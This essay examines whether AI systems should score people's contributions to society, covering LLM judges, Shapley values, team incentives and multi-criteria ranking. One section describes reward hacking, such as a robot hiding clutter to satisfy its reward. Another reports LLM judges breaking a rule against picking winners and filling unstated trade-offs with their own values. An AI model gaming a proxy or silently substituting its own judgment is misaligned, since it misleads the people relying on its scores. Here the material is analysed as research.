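# Should AI systems score and rank people's contributions to society?

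## What does it mean for an AI system to score a person's contribution?

Scoring people's contributions means turning records of what they have done into numbers or grades that represent how much good they add. The idea is older than computers. Today, universities count citations, ride-hailing companies average star ratings, and governments rank would-be immigrants by points. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text, let institutions grade a wider range of people and work, because they can read a CV, a grant application or a year of work messages and return a grade. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. A scorer is any procedure that turns records about a person into a number or grade, such as a points table or an LLM.

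### Contribution, merit and desert

A person's contribution is what their activity adds to the good of others, whether or not anyone pays for it or records it. Merit is what is praiseworthy in a person's conduct or work. Desert is the claim that someone ought to receive a reward or penalty because of what they did. People often treat the three as the same thing in everyday speech, and an AI system can measure one while its users believe it measures another.

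A person's contribution is different from their merit. Suppose a careless medical researcher mislabels samples, skips controls, and by accident finds a compound that saves thousands of lives. Another plans a trial well, runs it honestly for six years, and learns that the drug does not work. The careless researcher has contributed far more, even allowing that the failed trial spares others from repeating it, but the careful one has more merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) treats merit as something internal, for which outcomes are only evidence: a Nobel Prize suggests that a physicist is good, but he may have stolen the research.

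It is harder to say whether the careful researcher or the careless one deserves a prize. Philosophers commonly write a desert claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", the form used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, and the dispute is over B, the desert base. The careful researcher has the better claim if the base is effort, and the careless one does if it is performance. Joel Feinberg, whose examples open the discussion of desert bases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, thought it uncontroversial that a researcher might deserve gratitude for perfecting a disease-preventing serum, which favours performance. Other philosophers hold that people can deserve things only on a basis for which they are responsible, which would weaken a claim that rests on luck. Critics reply that diners poisoned by a restaurant deserve compensation, though they did nothing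 to cause the harm. Luck and skill are often mixed in practice, and *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) notes that reasonable desert bases are hard to find when nobody can separate the two.

Desert also differs from entitlement, which comes from rules. If the prize committee's rules reward discovery, the careless researcher is entitled to the prize whether or not she deserves it. A scoring scheme with published rules and rewards likewise creates entitlements, and people can still ask whether they match what anyone deserves.

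### From activity to consequence

Scoring a person's contribution involves five steps (activity, record, proxy, score and consequence), and information can be lost at each one. Someone does something, and part of it is recorded. A designer picks a recorded quantity as a proxy, or stand-in, for the contribution, which nobody can observe directly. A formula or model turns one or more proxies into a score, and then someone acts on it.

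Much of what people do is never recorded, such as an hour spent talking a colleague out of a bad experiment, or a careful researcher's trial that no journal publishes. Records can also mislead about things that look simple to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's income over a rolling month. Paydays on 30 March and 29 April could fall inside the same month, so the system could count two monthly wages of £1,000 as a monthly income of £2,000 and deny the claimant support.

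An accurate record can still be a poor proxy. Many American health programmes use the cost of patients' care to identify those who need care most. But people with little access to doctors cost less than equally ill people with better access, so even correct bills can understate their need. Jacobs and Wallach report that in one model that used cost this way, only 18% of the patients chosen for extra help were Black, although the country's racial gaps in health would lead one to expect the opposite pattern.

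Combining proxies into a single score hides how a person earned it. A teacher who helps struggling pupils catch up and a teacher who challenges gifted ones may both score 70. People who act on the score also tend to overlook its margin of error. A cut-off at 70 separates a teacher who scored 69 from one who scored 70, even if measurement error could easily have reversed their scores. A school can also build a score to find teachers who need help, then use it a year later to choose whom to dismiss.

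### Who sets the standard, and where can people read it?

A points table is the easiest of the four main kinds of scorer to inspect. Canada uses one for skilled immigrants and publishes every line of it in *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*. Under the version of 3 November 2026, an applicant without a spouse gets 110 points for being in their twenties and none for being 45 or older. A doctorate is worth 150. A year of Canadian work in an occupation that pays at least twice the median wage adds 70 on top of the points for length of experience. A brother or sister in Canada is worth 15, the same as the bonus for a one- or two-year Canadian credential. The table gives no points for raising children, nursing a parent or volunteering.

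The immigration department, IRCC, sets these points, and its reasons are also public. According to IRCC's *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry's Federal High Skilled Programs*, the system is meant to find the candidates most likely to succeed economically. The paper proposed using an occupation's typical wage rather than the applicant's own pay, partly because people might otherwise work excessive hours in badly paid jobs to show a high income. So the table mainly forecasts earnings. Someone who thinks earnings are a bad guide to contribution can point to the lines they would change.

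An average of human ratings may combine as many standards as there are raters, most of them unwritten. A written rubric, meaning a list of criteria for the grader, can still leave room for different standards. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined marks for essays in the Thai bar exam. On one disputed answer, three examiners and three LLM judges all saw which citation the candidate had failed to name. They disagreed about how many marks to deduct because the marking rules did not cover such an omission. One examiner read the rules strictly, two gave a mark in the upper band, and the LLM judges' marks fell in between. A larger panel of 29 raters split the same way. Averaging those marks would combine two readings of the rules into what looks like a single judgment.

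A statistical model's designers choose what it should estimate or predict, and its weights come from past data. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores as the proxy for good teaching. The documentation for EVAAS, a widely used model of this kind, explains how it works, so anyone who knows enough statistics can examine its assumptions. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is more opaque. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but the full mathematics is not readily available.

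The past outcome is often somebody's decision. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses bank loans to distinguish the recorded decision from the one the applicant deserved, which nobody can observe. If loan officers treated one group unfairly, a model trained to predict their decisions will learn that unfairness.

An LLM judge's standard comes partly from its instructions, which anyone with access to them can read. The rest comes from training and is not written down anywhere. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts can be explained by its own marks on the separate criteria. The figure was 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Both models are old by now, but a spread that wide means a published rubric is weak evidence of the standard a judge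 applies.

Even an obedient judge may find that the rubric does not settle the case. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a small example with two answers to a question about how to reach a campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one way and keeps to twelve words. There are four criteria, and each answer passes two:

| Criterion | A | B | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
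|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first set of weights, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Both sets are consistent with the rubric, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. If a judge names one without declaring the extra premise, Pan and colleagues call this a "silent value completion". The same problem would arise with a rubric that included originality and generosity to students but didn't specify how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

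### Scores, rankings and decisions

A score can describe one person alone, but a ranking orders many people, so one can rise only if another falls. Canada's immigration system uses both. The staff guidance in IRCC's *Express Entry* explains that software scores each profile and then ranks it against all the others in the pool when a round of invitations takes place. Only the top candidates receive an invitation, so an applicant whose score never changes can lose their place because stronger applicants joined the pool.

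Rankings also omit how much people's contributions differ. Aristotle held that rewards should be proportional to merit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to three people who share 100 units of some good. If C has twice the merit of A and of B, the just shares are 25, 25 and 50. A ranking with C first and A and B tied is consistent with those shares, but also with 33, 33 and 34.

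Scoring a person requires more assumptions than scoring their work. Someone marking an essay can judge it directly, but to judge the writer by it, they must assume that the work is the writer's own, that it is typical, and that the conditions were fair. The encyclopedia's entry on meritocracy describes a case where the conditions are unfair. Daryl is a faster and more careful worker than John, but he would make fewer widgets at the factory because the staff are racists and he belongs to the race they dislike. A count of his widgets would measure his output correctly but understate his merit. Social scoring is even further removed from any particular piece of work, since it rates people on their behaviour or character in ways that affect how others treat them. The EU bans some forms of it.

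Many operators describe their scores as advice that leaves the decision to a human. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to lenders, who decide on the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, the lender draws "strongly" on the score, and a poor one nearly always leads to refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU held that when a lender relies on the score this heavily, calculating it is already an automated decision under EU data protection law (see the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). On this view, whether a score is only advice depends on how often the human departs from it, even if the human formally makes the decision.

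### Reliability and validity

A scorer is reliable if it gives about the same score when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in the book, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Those reviews cast doubt on the score's validity.

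Reliability is no guarantee of validity, as a little arithmetic shows. Write each score as a sum:

score = true contribution + bias + random noise

Suppose that on some agreed scale one nurse, Ana, contributes 60 and another, Ben, contributes 50. Their hospital scores them by counting entries in patients' charts. Ben logs every small task separately, which adds 20 to his score, while Ana's bias is zero. Over three weeks Ana scores 59, 60 and 61, and Ben scores 69, 70 and 71. The scorer is very reliable, and it puts the two nurses in the wrong order every week. Averaging over a thousand weeks would cancel the noise and leave Ben's extra 20 points untouched. (Had the bias been the same for both, the ranking at least would have been right.)

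The example unrealistically assumes that we know the true values. For a real hospital, somebody must first define "contribution". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientists Adcock and Collier in holding that researchers must narrow a broad concept to a precise definition before they can ask whether the scores reflect it.

LLM judges can fail in the same way as the chart count. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. When an edit changed only the wording, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When human annotators confirmed that an edit had changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. The test covered claims rather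 than people, but an LLM used to assess researchers needs to detect when a paper claims more than it has shown.

### Why this is an alignment problem

AI researchers call a system aligned when it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Much of the difficulty lies in specification, which means stating a goal exactly enough for a machine to apply it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns that small errors in specification can have unacceptable results when a system optimises what was literally specified rather than what was intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything back where it belongs. The robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it may push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

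*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank options in the same order as the true objective. By this definition, a score that puts Ben above Ana when Ana contributed more is misspecified. People also learn what the system rewards and adapt to it, so the score becomes less informative once rewards depend on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

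Others can find the errors in a written standard, but when a system learns its standard, the people in charge may not know which judgments they have delegated to it. Human graders follow conventions that rubrics don't mention, such as comparing a language learner's essay with those of other learners. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that where a grade seemed to depend on this kind of background, every LLM judge it tested gave lower scores than the human raters. The judges may have read the rubric literally, but the data could not distinguish this from habits shared through training or a reluctance to give top marks.

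Better models solve part of this. Pan and colleagues gave model judges the exact marks on each criterion and a rule against picking a winner when the criteria conflicted. Six open-weight models running without step-by-step reasoning broke the rule in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, while models that did reason broke it twice in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, judged raw text under a rubric that left the trade-off open, it did not state the premise behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but it cannot recover a trade-off that nobody chose. When the people in charge disagree, as the Thai examiners did, the model has no single intention to match until they settle on one.

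## Can one person's contribution be separated from everyone else's?

The nurses Ana and Ben each made a separate contribution, which their hospital measured badly. But a patient on their ward also recovers because of the surgeon, the laboratory, the cleaners and perhaps a daughter who visits every day. Before any one of these people can be scored, somebody must decide how much of the recovery to credit to that person.

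### What would be missing without this person?

The usual starting point is the counterfactual test, which defines a person's contribution as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. It suits a potter who works alone. If she makes 40 bowls a week, her contribution is 40 bowls.

If we measure each person's contribution by how much less their team would make without them, the contributions can add up to more than the team made. Suppose A writes a computer program, and B and C sell it. A makes nothing without a seller, and the sellers make nothing without A's program. A and one seller together make £60,000 a year. All three make £90,000, because the two sellers compete for some of the same customers. If A left, the team would lose the whole £90,000, so that is A's contribution. If either seller left, the other two people would still make £60,000, so each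 seller's contribution is £30,000. The three contributions add up to £150,000, although the team made only £90,000.

Shrinking every share by the same factor would fix the total here, but the test can also produce a total that is too low. If two lifeguards pull a drowning man out of the sea, and either could have managed it alone, he would still have lived if only one of them had been there. The test therefore gives each lifeguard a contribution of zero, and scaling can't correct this because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

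The test correctly predicts what the firm would lose if B left and nothing else changed. But a manager who applies it to B and C separately, and then dismisses both, will expect to lose £60,000 and actually lose £90,000.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total in *A value for n-person games* (1953). Imagine that people join the team one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds. Then average over every order in which they could have joined. Three people can join in six orders (figures in thousands of pounds):

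| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The shares now add up to 90. For a team of n people, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the output of a group S, the sum runs over every group that leaves out person i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

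This is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Two people who would add the same amount to every group must get equal shares (symmetry), and someone who would add nothing to any group must get nothing (the null-player axiom). A person's share of two projects combined must equal the sum of their shares in each (additivity).

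The difficulty lies in the inputs. Shapley's introduction lists assumptions he inherited from earlier game theory, including that value is objective and transferable between people, and that a table of what each group could achieve adequately represents the situation. Whether different goods share a common unit is a separate question, but the table is hard to fill in even when everything is measured in pounds. Our three-person firm has seven possible groups and has probably observed the output of only one. A team of 30 has more than a billion, nearly all of which have never worked together. Analysts can save computing time by sampling some of the orders, but they still need to know what the sampled groups would have produced.

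Contributions are easier to separate in data markets, because an analyst can train a model on one combination of datasets and then on another. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) describes the Shapley value as widely used there to value each owner's data. Calculating it still takes a lot of computation. Nobody can run the same test on a society by replaying the last ten years without its schoolteachers, let alone without each possible subset of them.

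The shares also depend on who counts as one player. If we count B and C as a single sales department, neither A nor the department makes anything alone, but together they make 90, so each gets 45. A gets 5 less than before only because B and C are now grouped together. Someone dividing the credit for a vaccination campaign must likewise choose whether to count the health ministry as one contributor or thousands, and the axioms don't determine which to choose.

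Even a complete table would leave a problem with incentives, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) analysed in *It Pays to Brag?*. Suppose a programmer can either write a feature herself, which would be worth 1, or use someone else's finished library, which would be worth 100 but to which she adds nothing. The Shapley value gives her 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so she writes her own. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that any rule that satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and a weakened form of additivity must base credit only on the option the creator took. Such a rule gives her no credit for using someone else's better work instead of her own, so she may choose an option worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

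If the rule doesn't have to be additive, it can avoid this problem by splitting the value equally among everyone who would have contributed by any available route. The programmer would then get 50 for using the library and 0.5 for ignoring it. But the library's author would also get 0.5 for a product that contains none of their code, and equal division ignores how much each person did. Funders who pay open-source projects by scored contribution have to make this trade-off.

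### When only the team's output is visible

Economists came to this problem by asking how to pay people who work together. In a 1972 article on why firms exist, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The total weight loaded each day doesn't show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a monitor who watches how hard people work, pays them accordingly and keeps whatever is left over, which gives the monitor a reason to watch closely.

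Watching effort solves only part of this. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to their article, separates cases where finding each person's marginal product (what one more unit of their work adds) is expensive from cases where synergy makes it impossible. A and B make 60 together but nothing separately. A perfect recording of their working day would show who did what, but not how to divide the 60 between them. The Shapley value for the pair alone is 30 each because its symmetry axiom, which is a judgment about fairness, requires an equal split.

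Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a team could pay its members so that they work as hard as they should when nobody can observe individual effort. Suppose the members divide the whole output among themselves by some formula, such as equal shares for three workers. An extra hour from one worker would add £30 to output and cost that worker the equivalent of £20 in effort, so it is worth working. But the worker would receive only £10 of the £30, and so doesn't work the extra hour.

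A different pay formula cannot fix this. For everyone to make the right choice, each worker must lose £1 when their own slacking reduces output by £1. Since nobody knows who slacked, the formula has to cut everyone's pay by £1. Total pay for a team of n workers would then have to fall by £n when output fell by only £1, which is impossible if the team always pays out exactly what it makes. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes with the same title as the article, gives a full proof for both smooth formulas and those that jump at some level of output.

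A team can discourage slacking by not always sharing out everything it earns. The target is the output the team would produce if everyone worked properly. If the team reaches it, each member gets a bonus that more than compensates for their effort, and if it falls short, they get nothing. Anyone who slacks therefore loses their whole bonus. Someone outside the team has to keep the money when the target is missed, so Holmstrom suggested that firms whose owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

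Such a bonus motivates people without measuring what they contributed. Its size depends on how burdensome the effort is, and everyone loses their pay if one person slacks. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that the target scheme does not generally work when people dislike risk. He also studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when output is low. It can produce the right effort over a wider range of conditions than any other contract that pays out the full output, but the unpunished worker's higher pay is not evidence that they contributed more than the rest. An employer who wants effort and an institution that wants to know who deserves credit may therefore need different numbers.

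Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) showed in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that when an employer sees only a team's joint output, incentive contracts can be more efficient for small teams than for large ones. They also found American survey data consistent with this.

### Luck, replacements and accidents that never happened

Some luck affects everyone, and comparing people can filter out its effect. When a late frost damages every orchard in a valley, an owner learns more about a grower's work by comparing harvests across the valley than by looking at one alone. Holmstrom concluded that relative evaluation is valuable only for the information it yields, and that competition by itself adds nothing.

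Comparing people doesn't remove luck that affects only one of them. Suppose ten laboratories each test a compound with a one-in-ten chance of curing a disease, and one compound works. If the cure is worth 100, a score based on results gives one laboratory 100 and the others nothing, while a score based on expected value gives each of them 10. The expected-value score is a better guide to whose judgment to trust next time, but calculating it requires the odds as they stood before the tests, which in real research are usually guesses.

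A person's counterfactual contribution also depends on who could replace them. The only doctor in a remote village may save dozens of lives that nobody else would have saved. An equally good doctor in a large city treats as many people, but a colleague would have treated most of them if she had chosen another career. When a second doctor moves to the village, the first one's contribution drops, even though she treats the same patients just as well. Replaceability can therefore help a medical student decide where to work, but it is a poor basis for judging the merit of a doctor who already works there.

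Prevention is even harder to credit to one person, because nobody sees the accident that did not happen. Suppose a factory has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year under a lazy safety inspector and a 1% chance under a good one. Both inspectors would have no accidents in almost every year, so their records could hardly distinguish them even over a whole career. Across 10,000 factories, there would be about 200 accidents a year under lazy inspectors and 100 under good ones, a difference that is easy to detect. Data can therefore show that good inspection works without showing whether a particular inspector ever prevented an accident.

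Other contributions are recognized only long after they would have been scored. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866 and died in 1884, and biologists took little notice until 1900. A score issued in his lifetime would have given him almost nothing for work now taught in introductory genetics courses. His share is unclear even in hindsight, because the botanists who drew attention to his paper in 1900, including Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, had obtained similar results in their own plants. Genetics might have started at about the same time without him. People who admire Mendel for seeing it first are praising his merit, which the counterfactual test isn't designed to measure.

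### The human part of work done with AI

An AI collaborator makes one part of the problem easier, because an examiner can give the same task to the AI alone, as many times as needed, and observe the result for that entry in the table of possible groups. An examiner cannot rerun a project without one of its human members and keep everything else fixed.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) build an exam on this idea in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Candidates do realistic work tasks with a live AI assistant. The person's contribution is the difference that their judgment, actions and skill with AI make to the joint product, together with their ownership of it. The baseline is what the AI can do without them.

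The exam scores the finished work against a list of objectives, grouped into bands. A candidate reaches a band only by meeting every objective in it and in the bands below. A serious error caps the result, however good the rest is. An error is serious, roughly, if it would harm the organisation or mislead the recipient and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. Two identical documents get the same mark for the work, even if one candidate typed every word and the other typed none.

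Peh and colleagues give reasons for ignoring who drafted the text. Whoever sends a piece of work is responsible for it, and the recipient sees only the document and needs it to be right. Employers also care about what the person and the AI achieve together. Deducting marks for AI drafting would reward people for rewording sentences. Examiners also could not apply the rule consistently, because nobody can reliably tell who wrote what.

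Examiners use the log of AI use more narrowly, to check which materials the candidate supplied, how they explained the task to the AI, and where they sent each piece of data. Sending restricted data to an unapproved tool is a serious failure. Never using the AI is effectively one too, because the sitting then contains no evidence of the skill the exam tests. After submitting the work, the candidate answers questions about it without the AI. An answer is correct if it accurately describes the document, even where the document is wrong, so submitting bad work and not knowing what it says count as separate errors.

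The main threat is a candidate who pastes the task into the AI and returns its reply. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the strongest such effortless strategy the "AI floor". Write c for the floor and F for the probability that a candidate can do the human part of the task. The probability of passing is then

P = c + (1 − c)F

because a candidate who lacks the skill can still fall back on copying. With a floor of one half, a candidate who has a 50% chance of managing the human part passes 75% of the time. For candidates at that level, the question provides only a third of the information it would with no floor, and an exam would need three such questions to replace one.

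In a trial of 155 simulated copiers, one reached the passing standard, 85 produced correct and safe work that met only the basic band, and 69 fell below that. Of 16 draft questions, ten stopped a plain copier through the work itself, but only three of those ten also stopped the strongest effortless strategies in every condition, such as relaying each new message to the AI. No human candidates took part, and the institute where the authors work is developing the exam commercially. The floor also has to be measured again whenever the model changes. The design is a sensible way to examine a skill, but a high mark falls short of measuring what a person contributes over a year of work.

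*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applies a similar baseline to finished writing. Its name adapts a baseball statistic that compares a player with a cheap, readily available replacement. The method extracts a document's claims, has a model rebuild the text from fewer and fewer of them, and measures how surprising each version is to a model given only the task. The score is 0.7 if 70% of the claims must be removed before the text is no more surprising than what the model writes unaided. A peer reviewer who finds four real flaws and has an AI write them up can therefore score well, as she should. The method distinguished documents built on human ideas from generic AI text in news articles, peer reviews and essays. But the score doesn't measure whether a person's additions were any good, because a false claim can surprise a model as much as a discovery can. The same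 text will also tend to score lower as models improve.

A third approach is to trace the collaboration itself. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used LLM judges to analyse 638 logs of people working with chatbots, many of them GPT-4-era models. People did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping goals, and the AI did 96% to 99% of the execution. Whether the result is mostly the person's depends on how much shaping counts relative to execution, which can't be determined from the logs. The two also overlap, since users often thought of a new requirement only after they saw the AI's draft. When ten users saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Either people misjudge their own part badly, or an authoritative-looking chart easily sways them, or both; ten participants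 are too few to tell.

Researchers who publish with AI face a different demand, because readers want to know where an idea came from. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for information theorists, asks authors to describe the main components that AI helped develop. It treats a lemma supplied by an AI as AI-assisted even after a human has checked every line. It also concedes that contributions to a long collaboration may be too intertwined to reconstruct who did what. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a complete record of an AI's involvement cannot determine whether that involvement should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible when a judgment that the AI shaped causes harm.

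### When attribution works

Attribution is easiest when people's outputs add up. If A picks 40 crates of apples a day, B picks 30 and C picks 20, no matter who else is working, then the order in which they join doesn't change how much each person adds. The counterfactual test and the Shapley value therefore agree, and a foreman can measure each person's contribution by counting their crates.

Where people do depend on each other, an organisation can still learn a lot by varying who works with whom. Our software firm could try each of its seven possible groups for several months and fill in the table, provided the market stayed stable and nobody changed their behaviour because of the experiment. Larger organisations can't try every group, but they can rotate staff or assign cases at random. A call centre that routes callers to whichever agent is free can compare how many problems each agent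 solves, because difficult customers spread out evenly over thousands of calls. These methods work for outcomes that arrive quickly, happen often and have an agreed value. They work much less well for a parent, or for a scientist who has two important results in a lifetime.

When those conditions fail, an institution can still score the team as a whole or check whether someone did their job competently. An auditor can verify that the safety inspector examined every boiler and reported the cracked one without estimating how many explosions she prevented.

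## Can different kinds of contribution be placed on one scale?

Even if someone knew exactly how much each person had added to care, knowledge, art and public service, they would still have to decide how much knowledge is worth a given amount of care before they could rank people by their total contribution.

### Weights and rank reversal

Take a nurse who scores 9 out of 10 for care and 2 for knowledge, and a mathematician who scores 2 for care and 9 for knowledge. The usual method multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

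| | Care | Knowledge | Total if care weighs 0.6 and knowledge 0.4 | Total if care weighs 0.4 and knowledge 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Mathematician | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The nurse ranks first whenever care has more than half the weight. No further fact about either person could settle whether care should count for that much. Chen and Jagadish (2026) write in *The General Stability of Ranking* that the choice of weights reflects a judgment and does not come from the data.

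The meaning of a weight also depends on the scale it multiplies. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one point of care is worth one and a half points of knowledge. If a designer marks knowledge out of 20 instead of 10 and leaves the weights alone, the nurse gets 7.0 and the mathematician 8.4. This reverses their order, although neither person did anything different.

Some comparisons come out the same under any choice of weights. Chen and Jagadish give the example of a hiring committee that scores three candidates for aptitude and experience. A has 97 and 95, B has 99 and 89, and C has 84 and 94. A beats C on both criteria, so A ranks above C under every weighting. But A ranks above B only when the weight on aptitude is below 0.75. They measure a ranking's stability by the share of acceptable weightings that produce it, with partial credit for weightings that produce a similar one. Publishing that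 figure would help readers spot weights picked to produce a particular winner. A stable ranking can still be wrong, though, and its stability depends on which weights count as acceptable. For example, if a health ministry accepts only weights on care between 0.55 and 0.7, the nurse's lead over the mathematician is perfectly stable.

Adding up scores is only one way to combine them. A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for any shortfall on another, at a fixed rate. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compares it with methods that limit this, such as the geometric mean, which the UN uses in its Human Development Index, and the minimum, which counts only the lowest score. Suppose a nurse scores 9 for care and 2 for knowledge, a clinical researcher scores 5 for each,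 and the two criteria count equally. The ordinary average puts the nurse ahead by 5.5 to 5, but the researcher leads by 5 to 4.2 on the geometric mean and by 5 to 2 on the minimum.

For a country's wellbeing there is a good reason to penalise imbalance, since a high income can't fully compensate people for bad health. The reason doesn't carry over to individuals. A society needs both nursing and mathematics, but it doesn't need them from the same person, and a formula that marks the nurse down for proving no theorems just favours all-rounders over specialists. (A veto can make more sense: no number of good papers should offset faking the data in one.)

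When da Silva Vieira and colleagues used 17 methods to rank ten invented countries, most methods gave similar rankings, differing mainly on countries with unbalanced profiles. Most people have one job, so their profiles are probably far more unbalanced than any country's. The UN's expert group on measuring progress beyond GDP avoided the problem in its 2026 report by presenting a dashboard of separate indicators rather than a single index. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion calls an index a "mashup" if existing theory and practice barely constrain how its producer sets its many moving parts. A general score for contribution to society would be an extreme example of such an index.

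### Arrow's theorem, with criteria in place of voters

A designer might hope to do without weights by asking only who is ahead on more criteria. Add a painter and a third criterion, art, and suppose the rankings are as follows:

| | Care | Knowledge | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Nurse | Mathematician | Painter |
| 2nd | Painter | Nurse | Mathematician |
| 3rd | Mathematician | Painter | Nurse |

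Suppose a nurse beats a painter on care and knowledge, the painter beats a mathematician on care and art, and the mathematician beats the nurse on knowledge and art. Whoever the designer ranks first, one of the others is ahead on two of the three criteria.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is general. He was writing about voters, but researchers have since applied his theorem to criteria, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes. Arrow set four conditions for a rule that combines several rankings into one. The rule must produce an overall ranking whatever rankings go into it (unrestricted domain). If one person is ahead of another on every criterion, that person must rank higher overall (weak Pareto). No single criterion may prevail every time it ranks one person above another (non-dictatorship). The overall order of any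 two people must depend only on how the criteria rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more people to rank.

Okasha (2011) argued in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that all four conditions also apply when scientists judge rival theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Most of them seem just as reasonable for ranking people's contributions. Weak Pareto is hard to deny. A designer could give up non-dictatorship by ranking everyone on care and using knowledge only to break ties, but then the smallest difference in care would outweigh any discovery. Independence seems right too, because the painter's record has no bearing on whether the nurse contributed more than the mathematician.

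Unrestricted domain is more disputed. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given alternatives in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons needn't handle every conceivable pattern of rankings. Her objection is weaker when the alternatives are people. The standard for good care may stay fixed, but the nurse's record will look different in five years, and somebody has to write the scoring rule before seeing the records.

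The most promising way out is to measure how far apart people are, which rankings omit. Okasha follows the economist Amartya Sen in asking what happens if a rule can use that information. Differences between scores must then be meaningful within each criterion and also comparable across criteria. We would need to know, for example, whether a step from 2 to 9 in care is as large as a step from 2 to 9 in knowledge, a question the weighted sum answered by assumption.

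Multiplying scores solves part of the problem. If every criterion has a true zero and nobody scores below it, percentage gains are comparable even when the units are not. The nurse and the mathematician then tie at 18, and marking knowledge out of 20 instead of 10 doubles both products without changing the order. But a designer can still weight the criteria by raising each score to a different power before multiplying. Anyone who scores zero on one criterion also gets zero overall, and it is unclear what zero originality would be.

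Stegenga (2015), in a reply to Okasha also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubted that such measures are often available. One way to measure a statistical model's simplicity is to count its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s had no parameters to count when they debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA. Similarly, there are many measures of a researcher's papers but almost none of a neighbour's kindness.

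In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) proposes a less demanding method where scientists grade theories on each criterion and combine the grades by majority judgment, which builds on the median. This can escape Arrow's result if "excellent" means the same thing on every criterion, but whether it does for care and mathematics is much of what was in dispute. The median also puts specialists at a disadvantage. A nurse graded "excellent" for care and "poor" for knowledge and art has a median of "poor", and ranks below somebody graded "fair" on all three.

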